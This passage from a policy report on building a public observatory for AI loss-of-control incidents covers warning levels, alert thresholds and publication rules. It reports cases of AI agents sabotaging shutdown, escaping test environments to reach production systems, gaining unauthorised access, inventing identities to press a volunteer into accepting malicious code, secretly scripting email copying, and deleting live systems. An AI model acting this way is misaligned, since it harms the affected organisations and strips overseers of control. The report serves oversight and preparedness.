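| Purchasing records, budgets and filings that show an institution drifting | High | Medium | Anyone, where the law makes them public |
| Public code, including accidentally published passwords | High | Medium | Anyone |
| Entries in incident databases | High | Medium | Anyone |
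| Suppliers' security practices | Medium | Medium | Customers, and partly anyone |
| Statistical patterns in the infrastructure that agents use | Medium | Medium | Specialists with internet records |
| Odd sequences of decisions | Medium | Medium | The operator |
| Activity at a speed or length that no person could sustain | Medium | Low | The platform, and anyone if it is public |

The first trace is the Loss of Control Observatory's method, and it deserves its high rank for feasibility because the observatory has shown that it works at scale. The endorsement isn't wholly independent, though, because Tommy Shaffer Shane, first author on *Scheming in the wild*, was also the expert adviser to Bollinger and colleagues.

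The paper is less persuasive about monitoring computer networks. Capable agents often depend on models that run in the data centres of a few cloud companies, and the interviewees had most confidence in watching the traffic to those companies. The paper describes this as possible without privileged access, but it also compares the technique to signals intelligence, the interception of communications, and acknowledges that the cloud companies are the ones that can see the traffic. An outsider can consult public registers of website addresses and security certificates, but can't normally see what a hospital's server sends to a cloud provider. A body restricted to public sources therefore has reason to seek an agreement with the cloud companies, and its first-year work plan shouldn't list traffic monitoring as something analysts can do using public sources alone.

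Outsiders sometimes find traces of incidents in the systems that AI agents target. Transluce, a research lab, reported in September 2026 that AI agents had apparently tried to hack Library and Archives Canada in May and June, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The discovery came more than three months after the attempts, which is soon enough to help improve a website's defences but far too late to interrupt the attempts.

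Bollinger and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of danger. In the first, an agent escapes its environment and gathers resources for itself, which would take abilities that current systems haven't fully demonstrated. In the second, an institution deploys an agent legitimately and the agent goes beyond what anybody intended. The second kind needs no new abilities, so they want near-term monitoring to concentrate on it. Their example is an AI coding tool at Amazon's cloud business, which in December 2025 tried to fix a routine bug by deleting and rebuilding a live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

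The interviewees added that people check an agent's work less carefully as it proves useful, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to delegate. Evidence of this can be found in how staff behave. For instance, a hospital could record how often clinicians reject an AI system's suggestions and investigate a steady fall. Some of this evidence reaches the public through purchasing records and audits. A government can require its own departments to publish these, so this is one of the few areas where a public observatory might start with better information than the AI companies have.

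All twelve rankings rest on the judgement of 14 anonymous people, and they haven't been tested against a confirmed case of an AI system permanently escaping control, because there hasn't been one. But their conclusion that public sources can't replace closed data fits the evidence so far. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The agent never ran the scripts or sent an email, so there was probably nothing for outsiders to see.

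## Deciding when to raise an alert

The OpenAI agent that wrote scripts to copy emails did no known damage, but an official who read about it on 18 November still had to decide whether to call anyone. Without agreed rules, that decision depends on who is on duty and how alarming the headline is. An observatory should therefore settle in advance how much evidence an alert requires, who else must confirm that evidence, who decides, and what happens next.

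The scheme below is an illustration for a public safety agency worried about AI agents. It doesn't describe any existing system.

| Level | Threshold | Corroboration | Who decides | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check | One credible report that an agent entered a system without permission | None yet | Duty analyst | Ask the victim and the developer for logs within a day |
| Prepare | Similar intrusions at two unrelated organisations within 90 days | Logs or an admission from at least one of them | Director of the observatory | Hospitals and utilities restrict what their AI agents can reach |
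| Act | An operator has tried to stop an agent and failed, or an agent is disrupting an essential service | Two sources with separate evidence | Head of the public safety agency, or a named deputy | Start the emergency plan and disconnect affected systems |

Writing the thresholds down early makes them harder to move when an alert would embarrass a minister or a large employer. Each alert level should also lapse after a fixed period, say 30 days, unless the decision-maker renews it. Otherwise nobody has a reason to lower the level, and staff stop noticing it.

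Two newspapers that quote the same post count as one source. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had better support because the company reconstructed it from its own records and OpenAI separately acknowledged that its models were responsible.

Each decision should be made by the most junior person who can take responsibility for its consequences. Canada's disease-monitoring network issued only one alert in 2019, after senior managers had begun approving each one. An analyst shouldn't need a minister's signature to ask a company for its logs, but disconnecting a hospital's computers should require approval from someone senior enough to answer for cancelled operations.

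### A warning framework for loss of control

Gladstone's 2024 plan called for a framework of "indications and warnings" for AI, based on a method American intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop deployments. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, has since published one for loss of control in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026). The framework draws on four closed meetings with AI companies, safety researchers and policy experts, along with interviews and two crisis exercises.

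They use "indicator" for a behaviour that could signal progress towards loss of control if an AI system showed it, and "indication" for documented evidence that a system has shown that behaviour, in a laboratory or in use. For example, resisting being switched off is an indicator, and the experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials is an indication.

There are seven indicators:

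| Indicator | Behaviour | Sign or example |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursuing misaligned goals while appearing aligned | Missing or inconsistent reasoning records, invented justifications |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable users or weak oversight | Pressing an operator to grant more access |
| Deception | Systematically creating false beliefs in people | Different answers in tests and in real use |
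| Self-preserving behaviour | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | Disabling a shutdown script |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, permissions or other outside resources without approval | Unexpected network connections, unusual requests for permission |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only in training | A chatbot trained for high satisfaction ratings that agrees with dangerous mistakes |
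| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becoming less truthful or less compliant with safety rules | Unlogged changes to the model |

Some of these definitions are too broad to use for triggering alerts. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count insecure programming as goal misgeneralisation, citing an analysis that found security flaws in about 12% of more than 7,700 files of AI-generated code. The flaws matter to anyone who uses the code, but human programmers write insecure code too. An observatory that adopted this definition would find indications of goal misgeneralisation every day.

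The framework has five warning levels above a baseline of zero. "Production" here means real use, as opposed to research or testing.

| Level | Criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or production |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2, medium | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings that point to the same indicator; and/or behaviour that appears in deployment but remains sporadic |
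| 3, high | Several production incidents with consistent patterns across deployments or uses; two or more indicators in the same system or context; and/or signs becoming more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
| 4, severe | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; and/or systems that can operate outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms |
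| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective and harm at scale; and/or a system that has successfully pursued misaligned goals by itself, with effects spreading through connected systems or critical infrastructure |

In the IST schema, the alert level rises as behaviour moves from the laboratory into ordinary use, recurs in different places, or combines several indicators. Concealment and harm raise it further, and at the highest level people can no longer correct the system. Volcano observatories lower their alert levels when unrest fades, but the IST criteria include no way to lower the level and no time period after which an old incident stops counting. If the criteria are read literally, one isolated production incident permanently rules out Levels 0 and 1.

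Tkeshelashvili and colleagues wanted the levels to help governments and companies agree on responses before a crisis. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* about the framework, Verma says the aim is to help policymakers identify when to pause, take stock and intervene. But the framework doesn't assign an action or a decision-maker to any level. A government that adopted it would have to add these itself, as in the last two columns of the illustrative table above.

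### Testing the Level 2 judgement

In February 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues declined to say which level applied. On 6 August, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed three recent sets of incidents at Level 2.

| Incident | What happened | Indicators that IST assigned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face | Models escaped a test environment and reached a production database, taking about 17,600 actions over four and a half days | Unauthorised resource acquisition, goal misgeneralisation |
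| Anthropic's evaluations | In six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models reached the open internet, gaining unauthorised access to three organisations' systems | Unauthorised resource acquisition |
| AISI's cyber tests | A Claude agent invented online identities to press a volunteer into accepting malicious code, which he or she refused | Unauthorised resource acquisition, deception, manipulation |

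IST argues that the behaviour had moved beyond testing and that all three cases showed the same indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition. That satisfies Level 2. But the cases also appear to satisfy criteria for Level 3. If "and/or" has its usual meaning, two or more indicators in the same system are enough, and by IST's account the Hugging Face case had two and the AISI case had three.

There is also evidence for another Level 3 criterion, growing sophistication. OpenAI disclosed that earlier models gave up at the same obstacle in the test environment, while the later ones got through. IST reports this but does not discuss what it implies for the level.

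The AISI case meets part of Level 4, since it combined three indicators and the fake identities look like strategic concealment. But AISI reported no resulting harm, and three sets of incidents are hardly widespread. The schema's punctuation doesn't make clear whether a case must include every item in Level 4's first group or just one, so it is uncertain whether the AISI case belongs there. If one were enough, the world had probably reached Level 4 before IST published the schema. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues had already discussed the Replit coding agent that deleted a company's database, linking its behaviour to deception, self-preservation and scheming.

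A sceptic could argue for a lower level because all three cases began in evaluations, some safety classifiers were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and each agent had some route to the internet. In Anthropic's tests, the prompt wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access. The schema also doesn't specify whether "production" refers to the victims' systems, which were in production, or to the agents, which were being tested. But Level 1 requires that no indications appear in real use, and that is hard to claim given the Loss of Control Observatory's records. Its many similar cases involving coding agents come close to the "consistent patterns" of Level 3.

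Level 2 is therefore better read as a minimum, and Level 3 fits the published criteria more closely. IST may have applied the shorter version of its schema, which appears in the web summary of *AI Loss of Control Risk*. That version omits the criterion of two or more indicators at Level 3 and mentions only multiple production incidents with consistent patterns.

Counting indicators is a weak test because their definitions overlap. Somebody who uses a false name to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code is deceiving him, manipulating him and seeking unauthorised access in a single act. An observatory could count separate acts instead, and have two analysts grade each case without seeing each other's answers. It should also grade individual incidents separately from the general situation. A single scale that mixes criteria for one incident, such as "three indicators in a single case",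 with criteria for the general situation, such as "widespread production incidents", will keep producing disputes of this kind.

At Level 2, IST recommended that policymakers and developers pay attention, ask questions and seek clarity. A safety agency can be more specific by asking government departments about the three conditions that the incidents shared: which of their AI agents have internet access, which of those run without real-time monitoring, and who has permission to turn safeguards off. These questions are worth asking whether the correct level is 2 or 3.

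### When a warning becomes an emergency

Before IST published its levels, RAND, an American research organisation, had found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*). AI companies' safety frameworks differed on how to escalate a risk. There was also no consensus on the best warning signs or on which capabilities could lead to loss of control.

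Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition and criteria for detection, and that governments consider making developers report risks and incidents. They want developers to write escalation procedures and rehearse them regularly. IST's schema provides possible criteria, but a civil protection officer still can't tell from it whether Level 3 means opening the emergency control room.

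Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) offers a way to define an emergency. Apollo, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, drew 12 scenarios from a review of 130 works and graded them by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). "Deviation" covers events that cause less economic damage than the threshold US agencies use for a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but not impossible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control means human extinction.

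A damage threshold is useful for deciding when emergency powers apply, because officials already use such thresholds for floods and pandemics. But it is crossed far too late to serve as a warning. A government could therefore use evidence of behaviour, as IST does, to decide when to prepare, and reserve the damage threshold for powers that would be hard to justify before harm has occurred. It should also consider how hard an incident will be to stop. An agent that has disrupted one clinic but keeps restarting after its operator shuts it down may deserve a faster response than one that caused a bigger outage that is now over.

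Britain hadn't settled these questions when the Hugging Face incident happened. In a letter published by UK Parliament, a committee asked the government what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, a planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require data centres and essential services, such as health and water, to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. An alert system needs a threshold and a deadline fixed in advance, and this rule has both, but it might not cover an agent that misbehaved inside an AI company without attacking anyone.

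### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even a good detection system produces mostly false alarms when the event it looks for is rare. Suppose, with invented figures throughout, that a serious AI event occurs in 1% of months. The observatory's system raises an alert in 80% of those months, but also in 5% of quiet months. The share of alerts that are real is

*p* × *s* / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

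where *p* is the share of months with an event, *s* the share of events that the system catches, and *f* the share of quiet months in which it fires anyway. In 10,000 months there would be 100 with an event and 9,900 without. The system would give 80 real alerts and 495 false ones, so about 14% of its alerts would be real.

The table shows what changes under other settings, over the same imaginary 10,000 months.

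| System | Real alerts | Missed events | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, fires in 5% of quiet months | 80 | 20 | 495 | 14% |
| Catches 80%, fires in 2% of quiet months | 80 | 20 | 198 | 29% |
| Catches 60%, fires in 2% of quiet months | 60 | 40 | 198 | 23% |
| Requires two independent sources, each as in the first row | 64 | 36 | 25 | 72% |

Cutting false alarms to 2% doubles the share of alerts that are real. The third row is more typical when an observatory only demands stronger evidence, because the stricter rule also rejects some real events. Obtaining better evidence can reduce both false alarms and missed events, for example when a developer supplies logs that settle a doubtful case.

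A second source raises the share of real alerts far more, but only if its errors are independent of the first source's. If it repeated half of the first source's false alarms, there would be about 248 false alarms instead of 25, and only a fifth of the alerts would be real. Two analysts who both rely on posts from X can easily make the same mistake, which is less likely with a cloud company's network records and a hospital's own logs.

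Under the first row's settings, an alert comes about once every 17 months. An official in the job for five years would see about three alerts, with roughly a 60% chance that none of them was real. She might reasonably conclude that the system was broken, even though it was working as designed. The observatory should tell her beforehand how often alerts at each level are likely to be wrong.

The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on the action. An action is worth taking, on average, if the chance that the alert is real exceeds the cost of acting divided by the damage that acting would prevent. Putting extra staff on duty might cost £100,000 and prevent £5 million of damage in a real event, so it is worthwhile if more than 2% of alerts are real. An alert with a 14% chance of being real easily justifies it. Disconnecting hospital networks might cost £20 million, mostly through cancelled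 treatment, and prevent £50 million of damage. That requires a chance of more than 40%, which only the two-source rule in the table provides.

A low alert level should therefore trigger actions that take little effort and can be reversed, and officials should expect it to be wrong most of the time. A high level should normally require corroboration, because the actions it triggers can do harm. But the two-source rule misses 36 of the 100 events, compared with 20 for the first system. The low level has to remain in use alongside it, so that somebody is already checking when the second source is slow. Officials should also be allowed to act on one source in an emergency where waiting would lead to deaths, provided that they have to review the decision within hours.

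Nobody knows *p*, the share of months in which serious AI events occur. If it were 5% instead of 1%, about 46% of the first system's alerts would be real, and the hospital disconnection would be justified without a second source. Thresholds that are sensible this year may be much too cautious, or not cautious enough, next year.

### When the signs come too late

All this assumes there is something to detect before the damage begins. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that loss of control may happen in ways nobody foresaw, that the systems involved may already be widely used by Level 4, and that AI systems can act faster than people can respond.

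The hardest case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement, and those build better ones still. In November, the AI Security Institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent the prime minister a letter mainly about this process. The letter warns that signs of recursive self-improvement may appear only once it has begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relays a report by Politico.

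That is plausible because the early evidence would be inside companies. According to the letter, as reported by the business magazine Inc. Russia, developers increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. Suppose a model helped to build its successor in March, and the successor built another in June. If the company released the last of them in September, outsiders would first measure the effect six months after the process started, when the company might already have trained two more models.

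The evidence so far shows partial automation. Inc. Russia reports, citing the letter, that Claude did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic had not recorded any fully autonomous development of new models. At OpenAI, the average researcher directed agents that did the equivalent of almost six eight-hour workdays each day, up from about half a workday at the start of the year.

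AISI considers partial automation a danger in its own right. If AI systems produce more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check them, and a mistake those systems miss could affect the next generation of models.

The Straits Times quotes AISI's directors as "highly uncertain" that capabilities could outpace human oversight on the current course. They accept that progress could be slowed by shortages of computing power or training data, or by AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. Much of their evidence also comes from developers' self-assessments. But a government's warning may arrive late, so even though the date is uncertain, the government has to tie its decisions to something that happens earlier.

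A government could raise an alert based on the share of a developer's research that AI does. For example, it could agree that ministers will meet within 48 hours if a developer reports that AI leads half of its research tasks, or that people no longer check a random sample of the code AI writes. The threshold would have to differ between companies, since Anthropic counts tasks and OpenAI counts working days. The same meeting should follow if a developer stops publishing the figure, because otherwise the easiest way to avoid a meeting would be to stop reporting.

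AISI planned to propose voluntary standards within weeks for monitoring frontier models, openness about automated research, and risk management. These could make the figures comparable, but outsiders would still need a way to verify them.

Britain's AI Cabinet Committee could take the larger decisions, such as whether to ask developers to stop a training run. 10 Downing Street announced the committee, chaired by the prime minister, on the day the letter appeared. A committee is poorly suited to handling an emergency in the middle of the night, so it should delegate urgent steps to a named official and specify which ones that official may take alone.

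The government could also draft its requests to developers now. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen safety, according to WSOC-TV. A company can evidently pause when it chooses. Ministers could ask each developer to state publicly what would make it pause, for how long, and who outside the company would check the results before it resumed. The companies could refuse, and a country where they don't train their models would have little power to insist, but it is better to learn of a refusal before an emergency than during one.

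Organisations can take some precautions without waiting for an alert. Apollo proposes limiting where organisations use AI systems, which tools they connect to them, and what the systems have permission to do, and argues that these limits can be set today despite the uncertainty about capabilities. For instance, a hospital's agent that drafts discharge letters doesn't need permission to delete patient records or contact outside servers. Removing those permissions reduces the damage from both ordinary faults and a system that is deliberately evading control, even if the observatory's alert comes a week late.

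## What to publish, how often, and what to withhold

Alerts should be rare, so most people will know an observatory through its regular publications. How often these appear should depend on how quickly the subject changes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks leading models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, this was an internal estimate that AISI made public only in May. If the trend held, the length had grown by more than half in the meantime. Over a year it would multiply by almost six, so an annual figure would be badly out of date well before the next one appeared.

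### Four publications

The set below is an illustration for an observatory with about fifteen staff. As far as is publicly known, no government publishes it.

| Publication | Readers | Length | Deadline | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident list | Security staff at hospitals, utilities and government departments | 150 words per entry | Two working days after an analyst has checked the report | Whether to restrict what an AI product can do |
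| Indicator bulletin | Officials who set security rules | One page for each of eight indicators | 9:30 a.m. on the second Tuesday of March, June, September and December | Whether to change a rule, such as the deadline for installing updates |
| Model note | Heads of security, and officials who approve software | Two pages | Three working days after a model's release, with test scores within 14 days | Whether staff may use the model, and with what permissions |
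| Annual assessment | Ministers, legislators and the finance ministry | 40 pages, with a four-page summary | First Tuesday of October, before the budget | Next year's spending, laws and alert thresholds |

Each entry in the incident list should carry a status, such as "reported", "confirmed" or "withdrawn", and withdrawn entries should stay on the page so that people who acted on them can see what changed. Each entry should also include the ID numbers that existing incident collections have given the same event. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. Shared ID numbers would let two countries discover that they are looking at the same faulty product.

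The observatory needs a rule for which models get a model note, or staff will argue about it with each release. A simple rule would be to write one for any model that enters the top five on sale or the top five open-weight models. The deadline is realistic, since AISI has published similar notes within a week of a model's announcement. The first version would rely mostly on the developer's own claims and should say so. The note should name the tools and software that the observatory tested with the model, because permissions to use email or run programs can matter more to a hospital than the model's name.

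A small country can contribute tests in its own language, which larger institutes may not provide. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites machine translations into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides". A model that refuses dangerous requests in English may also refuse them less reliably in another language, and buyers in that country need to know this.

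Forecasts in the annual assessment should give an event, a date, a probability and a way to settle the result, so that the outcome is hard to dispute. A forecast might read, "There is a 60% chance that by 30 September 2027 an open-weight model will solve AISI's hardest simulated network in at least three of ten attempts. If AISI doesn't run the test, the forecast is void." The probability here is invented.

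A small staff can manage this work. Suppose that each year they log 50 incidents a month at half a day each, write 20 model notes at five days each and four bulletins at 40 days each, and spend 200 days on an annual assessment. That comes to 760 working days a year, or about four full-time analysts, with the incident list taking the most time at 300 days.

### What existing reports provide

The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) is the existing publication closest in subject. It covers cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence over people (AISI, *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025). AISI drew on two years of tests of more than 30 models and combined the results to show broad trends (techUK, *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, 2025). Combining results makes it easier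 to publish findings from confidential tests, but it is little help to an official choosing between two products.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) doesn't appear to have published a second edition by early December 2026. It has released its later findings one at a time. On 2 December, for instance, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening in its tests of unreleased models. Separate posts get urgent findings out sooner, but an official who has seen no new post about biology can't tell whether AISI found no change, hasn't run the tests or has decided not to publish. A bulletin with a fixed list of indicators that included biology would need an entry for it in every edition, even if the entry was only "no new evidence".

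The *International AI Safety Report 2026* assesses existing research instead of conducting its own tests. According to its press release, more than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. Two shorter updates followed the first edition in autumn 2025 because, according to the first update's foreword, the field was moving too quickly for one publication a year. The law firm Trowers notes that the 2026 edition includes scenarios and forecasts, drawing on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, but makes no specific policy recommendations. Leaving out recommendations helps experts from many countries work together, but a health ministry must then decide for itself what the findings mean for its hospitals.

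Some of the report's figures were soon out of date. In February the report said that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems each week. By July the UN panel put weekly users of conversational AI at over a billion. The definitions may differ slightly, but anyone who quoted the February figure in a speech that autumn was probably understating AI use by a wide margin.

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its next annual report is due in time for a meeting in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report* page. Co-chair Maria Ressa said the panel included a finding only if there was broad scientific consensus, The National reported in *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). No member has to endorse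 every point.

When a panel of 40 scientists from 37 countries agrees on a finding, a government can't easily dismiss it. But consensus takes time to form, and an observatory exists partly to report signs that experts still dispute. The panel calls this problem an "evidence dilemma", because by the time officials have good evidence, it may be too late to act. Its predictions can also be hard to check. It expects that, if the trend continues, AI agents will "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks, but without a date nobody can later judge whether the prediction was right.

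The panel can work faster on single topics. It published a brief on the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 September, about two months after the event. The brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), repeats this caution but also says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". Many journalists will read only the press release, so the analysts who wrote a finding should approve every sentence the press office publishes about it.

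OECD.AI publishes the fastest of the four. Its online charts track research papers, investment and jobs, alongside the policy database and the monitor of incidents in the news. They are useful background but don't include tests of dangerous capabilities or an overall judgement of what the figures mean.

| Publication | What it measures | Speed | How it states confidence | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
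| AISI's Trends Report | Capabilities and safeguards in AISI's own tests | One edition, in December 2025, then separate posts | Measured trends, with caveats in words | Most results for individual models |
| International AI Safety Report | Published research on capabilities, risks and safeguards | Yearly, with two updates in 2025 | Discussion of the evidence, with scenarios and forecasts | Its own tests, and policy recommendations |
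| OECD.AI's dashboards | Policies, research, investment, jobs and reported incidents | Continuous | Notes on method | Tests of dangerous capabilities, and an overall judgement |
| UN panel's reports | Published research in seven areas, from science to child safety | Yearly, with briefs in between | Broad consensus, with a list of gaps in the evidence | Military uses, which its mandate excludes |

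None of the four publishes a consistent set of dangerous-capability indicators on fixed dates, with a range for each indicator and a decision that depends on it. A national observatory should fill this gap first. The annual assessment is the easiest of the four illustrative publications to cut, because two international groups already write one. A short national supplement to their reports, with forecasts, might be enough.

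### A sample bulletin entry

The entry below is an illustration, but its measurements are real. AISI's estimates come from ITPro and from Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

| Item | Cyber capability of leading AI models, issue of 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Value | The length of cyber task that leading models complete 80% of the time doubles every 4.7 months |
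| Date | AISI made the estimate in February 2026 and published it in May; other evidence runs to 2 December |
| Source | AISI's cyber tests, with METR's software tests for comparison |
| Range | 4 to 8 months, the spread of recent published estimates; not a statistical interval |
| Confidence | High that task length doubles in under a year; low that 4.7 months is the current rate; low about success against well-defended networks |
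| Change since last estimate | Faster: AISI's estimate in November 2025 was 8 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the newer trend, and in December AISI reported that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest simulated network |
| Limits | AISI capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens; the longest task takes an expert 12 hours |
| What would make us more concerned | An open-weight model solves the hardest network in three of ten attempts, or any model succeeds against active defenders |
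| What would make us less concerned | Two leading models in a row show no improvement on longer tasks, or an audit finds that many of the tasks have faulty checks |
| Decision affected | The health ministry's deadline for urgent updates, which it will review in January |

The range runs from METR's estimate of 4.2 months for software tasks to AISI's older figure of 8 months. If task length doubles every 4.2 months, it grows to about 7.2 times its starting value in a year, compared with about 2.8 times if it doubles every 8 months.

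The entry gives three confidence ratings because a single rating would mislead readers. The evidence that capability is rising quickly is strong, but the evidence about any particular hospital is weak. The bulletin should also define its terms. "High" could mean that the analysts think a claim is at least 90% likely to be true, and "low" that they think it is less than 60% likely.

This indicator will also soon stop being useful. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks, even with the limit on tokens. AISI found that without the limit, success rates would be too high to calculate a time horizon. The next issue should therefore add a harder measure alongside this one. AISI also cautioned against treating any one benchmark result as a precise measure of capability, and said it couldn't tell whether the two models represented a one-off jump or the start of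 a faster trend.

### Rules for release and correction

Britain's Code of Practice for Statistics is a good model for making such a bulletin credible. It governs official figures such as inflation and unemployment, and a separate regulator checks whether their producers follow it. Organisations outside the official statistics system can adopt it voluntarily, so an observatory could do so without a new law.

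Under the code, statisticians announce release dates in advance and a chief statistician decides the timing and content, so a minister can't hold back bad news until after an election without people noticing. An observatory should publish its bulletin dates a year ahead and explain any delay on the day. It can't schedule model notes this way, because developers choose when to release models, but it can commit to publishing each note within a set number of days of the model's release. It also needs an exception for urgent findings. If an indicator crosses an alert threshold in July, the director should publish that finding then instead of waiting for the September bulletin.

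British law generally limits ministers' early access to official figures to 24 hours, and the Office for National Statistics ended early access to its own figures in 2017. An observatory could give ministers the same 24 hours with the bulletin to prepare answers, and publish the names of everyone who had access. None of them should be able to change the text. The UN panel is similarly protected because the UN does not review or approve its findings. By contrast, AISI's November letter became public because the prime minister wanted it published.

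Developers may also deserve to see a draft, because they can spot a wrongly configured test or a detail that would help attackers. The observatory could give them two working days to comment on a model note, then publish which changes they requested and which it made. An emergency warning to a hospital is exempt from these limits and should go out at once, because its purpose is to get someone to act.

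The observatory should publish its specifications, software and analysis, except for test questions it needs to keep secret, so that outsiders can repeat the work and see what a score leaves out. For example, AISI limits the number of tokens a model can use, which keeps results comparable over time. A patient attacker has no such limit, and readers who know about it will understand that the score is not a maximum. The observatory should also announce any change of method before it sees the new results.

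An observatory should correct errors in its published indicators and keep the old figures visible beside the new ones. The Office for National Statistics did not revise its figure when it disclosed in June 2025 that it had overstated April's inflation rate as 3.5% instead of 3.4%, because a government department had supplied faulty data on vehicle tax. It left the published rate unchanged and used correct data from the following month. That can be sensible for inflation, because contracts and benefits depend on the published rate, but they don't depend on AI indicators.

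The observatory's corrections log should record the date, the old and new values, the cause, and whether any alert or official decision relied on the error. If a decision did, the observatory should telephone the people who made it, since they may never read the log. The log should also separate errors from updates based on new evidence. An estimate that changes because a better model has appeared wasn't a mistake, and readers who can't see the difference may needlessly lose trust in the observatory. The UN panel has made a start by promising to post updated versions of its brief with the earlier ones listed below.

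### Rules for withholding

Some findings would do harm if the observatory published them in full. The illustrative rules below are meant to help it withhold the dangerous part and publish the rest.

| Material | Publish | Withhold | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details that would help an attacker | The type of task, the score and whether the safeguards worked | Prompts that defeat safeguards, and working attack code | The developer has fixed the problem and a new test confirms it |
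| Unpatched flaws in software | Who makes the product, and when the observatory reported the flaw | How the flaw works and how to exploit it | 30 days after a fix, or 90 days after the report if there is no fix |
| Personal data | The product, the sector, the month and a paraphrase of what happened | Names, usernames, health details and links to posts | The person agrees |

The rule for software flaws follows Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products. The team gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw. If the maker fixes it in time, the team usually waits 30 days after the fix before publishing the details, so that users can install the update. In July 2025 it began announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire. Hospitals might need more than 30 days, because some medical equipment is hard to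 update. But the observatory can't extend the wait forever, since attackers can work out the flaw by studying the fix.

The first rule is hard to apply to open-weight models, because a developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. A prompt that bypasses such a model's safeguards stays useful to attackers as long as anyone runs the model. The observatory should keep the prompt private unless it has already spread widely, and tell readers plainly that the safeguards can be bypassed.

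Removing a name may not be enough to hide a person's identity. An entry about "a nurse at a rural maternity hospital" could identify one woman to everyone in her town. The analyst should ask whether a colleague could recognise her from the entry and, if so, make the description vaguer.

Rules for withholding information can easily become an excuse for secrecy, so someone other than the author should approve each decision to withhold, with a written reason and a date for review. The observatory should note in the public entry that something is missing and why. Embarrassment to a minister or a developer should never count as a reason. Each quarter, two outsiders with security clearance could read everything withheld and report publicly on whether they agreed with the decisions.

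The observatory also has to decide beforehand who will receive the parts it withholds. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to omit the methods from papers on making bird flu spread between ferrets. Health researchers in other countries had a legitimate need for those methods, but nobody had a workable way to give them only to the right people. The board reversed its position the following March after reviewing revised versions of the papers, and the journals published them. An observatory should have a list of named contacts in health, policing and cyber security before its first difficult case.

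### Whether publication helps wrongdoers

Even a bulletin with no technical details might give people ideas. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote that he and his colleagues had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only because their enemies kept worrying aloud about how easy the weapons were to make. The journalist Alan Cullison found the document on a computer he had bought in Kabul and published it in 2004. Al-Qaeda never managed to use an effective biological weapon, because it lacked the skill. If AI can supply some of that skill, drawing attention to such a weapon becomes more dangerous than it was in 1999.

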